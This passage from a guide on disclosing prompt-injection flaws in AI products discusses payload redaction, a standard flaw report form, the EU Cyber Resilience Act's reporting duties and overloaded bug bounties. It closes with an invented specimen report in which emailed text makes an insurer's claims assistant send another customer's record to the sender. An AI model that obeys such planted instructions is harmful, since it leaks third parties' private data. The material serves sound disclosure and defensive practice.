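Redaction is a compromise between publishing an attack in full and withholding it. The finder publishes the channel, the class of payload, the safeguards that failed and the measured success rate, but leaves out the payload's text. A skilled attacker can probably rebuild the attack from this, so redaction mainly stops people who would only have copied it. Publishing the text with a harmless request in place of the instruction to steal data doesn't add much protection, because anyone can change the request back.

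Some finders publish nothing about the payload. That makes sense while a flaw is open and customers can't reduce the risk, but it is hard to justify for long because outsiders have to take the finder and the vendor at their word. A CVE record doesn't need the payload text, and Microsoft's description of EchoLeak is a single sentence.

For most findings, the vendor should get the full payload privately, and the public should get a redacted account as soon as customers can do something to protect themselves. The finder can release the full payload later, once ordinary software blocks its effect and the other vendors known to be affected have had time to fix it. If the only fix is more training, delaying release may help little, because a reworded payload may still work.

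### A standard form for AI flaws

Software vendors have procedures for handling flaws that staff can reproduce on demand. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI needs its own procedures, partly because some attacks work across different companies' systems. It calls for a standard flaw report with rules of engagement for researchers, disclosure programmes with broad scope and legal protection, and a shared centre that passes reports to everyone affected.

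Their form asks for the system and version, when the flaw occurred, how to reproduce it, which policy it violates and who might be harmed. Their definition of "flaw" is broader than the CVE Program's definition of "vulnerability" and includes safety failures and other undesirable effects, so the form would also work for reporting a misleading claim summary.

Companies have taken up the legal part most visibly. For example, HackerOne, whose Ilona Cohen co-wrote the paper, has a safe harbour for AI research. The CVE working group's playbook may bring some consistency to security cases. No common form or central exchange for AI flaws seems to have become standard, so a finder whose payload works on four products still generally has to write to four companies in four formats.

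### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that people can connect to a device or network. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but its reporting duties started on 11 September 2026 and cover products already on sale.

A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning to the designated national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. The timetable is similar for severe incidents that affect the product's security, except that the final report is due a month after the fuller notification. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

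The Act's definition of a vulnerability includes a "susceptibility" that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems broad enough to cover a model that follows planted text. The Act also allows a mitigating measure in place of a complete fix, so a manufacturer probably can't avoid the duty by arguing that injection affects all language models.

Three other limits keep most injection findings out:

- **Exploitation.** There must be reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. The recitals exclude flaws that people find through good-faith testing. On the public evidence, EchoLeak would not have triggered the duty.
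- **Products on the market.** The insurer built its claims assistant for its own use and doesn't supply it to anyone, so it isn't a manufacturer of that system. This could change if it gave policyholders an app that relied on the assistant.
- **Online services.** The Act covers remote processing that the manufacturer designed, or had designed, and that its product needs in order to work. A model that customers reach only as a separate online service is probably outside.

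The duty could still arise during a test. If the firm finds a criminal's payload in the insurer's mailbox, and that payload has exploited a flaw in a purchased email tool, the insurer should tell the tool's maker at once. The maker's 24 hours start when it becomes aware of this. The insurer may have separate duties under data-protection law and the rules for financial companies.

### Companies that limit incoming reports

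Vendors now receive far more reports, many of them AI-generated and wrong. In July 2026, GitHub split its bug bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Apple limited the number of reports researchers could have open after unvalidated AI findings filled its queue, according to Ticong (2026) in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*.

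Google went further and stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source software bounty from 1 October, saying that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, adds that earlier reports are unaffected, that Google may still accept some reports through its cloud programme, and that it has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. The pause applies only to the open-source programme, so it doesn't close Google's separate route for reporting flaws in its AI products.

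Some of the extra work comes from valid reports. GitHub, which also assigns CVE identifiers, had published more than 7,000 of them in 2026 by the time of a security conference that summer. An official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said there that her team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time (Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026)). Participants in a July meeting also reported sharply higher workloads (the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026)).

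An injection report is at a disadvantage in such a queue because the person who checks it may try the payload twice, see nothing happen and dismiss it as invented. A finder can reduce that risk by describing the effect on another person in the first sentence, giving the number of successes and trials in the second, and sending one well-tested finding instead of a dozen variants. If a vendor's public programme is closed or full, a hired firm can ask the insurer, as the vendor's customer, to report the flaw through its support contract.

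### A specimen report for the insurer

The report below covers the email test under the specimen scope, and all its results are invented. The firm divided its 200 messages as suggested earlier, and payload 4 did best in the first tries.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | An emailed claim can make the assistant send another customer's record to the sender |
| Channel | The test mailbox, by ordinary email with visible text |
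| Permission | The signed scope for 9 to 20 November 2026, with written agreement from the mail vendor, model provider and cloud host. No departures from the scope |
| System | The production model, instructions and tools, with version numbers and settings, connected to a copy of the database |
| Trials | 60 new runs of payload 4, and 60 controls with neutral text in its place |
| Effect | The assistant looked up the wrong record in 27 of 60 runs and emailed its marker in 18 (30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 20% to 43%). No control run did either |
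| Data touched | Fake records only. The insurer searched its logs and found no real customer's data |
| Cause | The record tool accepts any customer's name that the model gives it |
| Remedy | The tool returns only the record of the customer whose claim is open. It takes that customer's identity from the claims system, never from the email or the model |
| Retest | 2 to 4 December, under a new scope with new fake records. In 60 runs of payload 4, the model asked for another customer's record 25 times. The tool refused every request, and no marker arrived |
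| Still open | The model continues to follow emailed instructions. The firm did not test the document store, web pages or misleading claim summaries |
| Payload text | In a restricted file, available to the insurer's head of security and the model provider |

The finding's status should be "reduced", because the remedy stopped the leak without changing how the model responds. The model requested the wrong record almost as often in the retest as before, and reporting only the final count of zero would hide this. The 25 refusals are better evidence that the remedy works than the count of zero, because the other 35 runs did not test it.

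The insurer's developers should also check whether a sender can open a claim in someone else's name, because the tool would then treat the victim as the right customer. The firm can't test that under the December scope, which covers only payload 4, so the report should list it as a separate test that needs its own permission.
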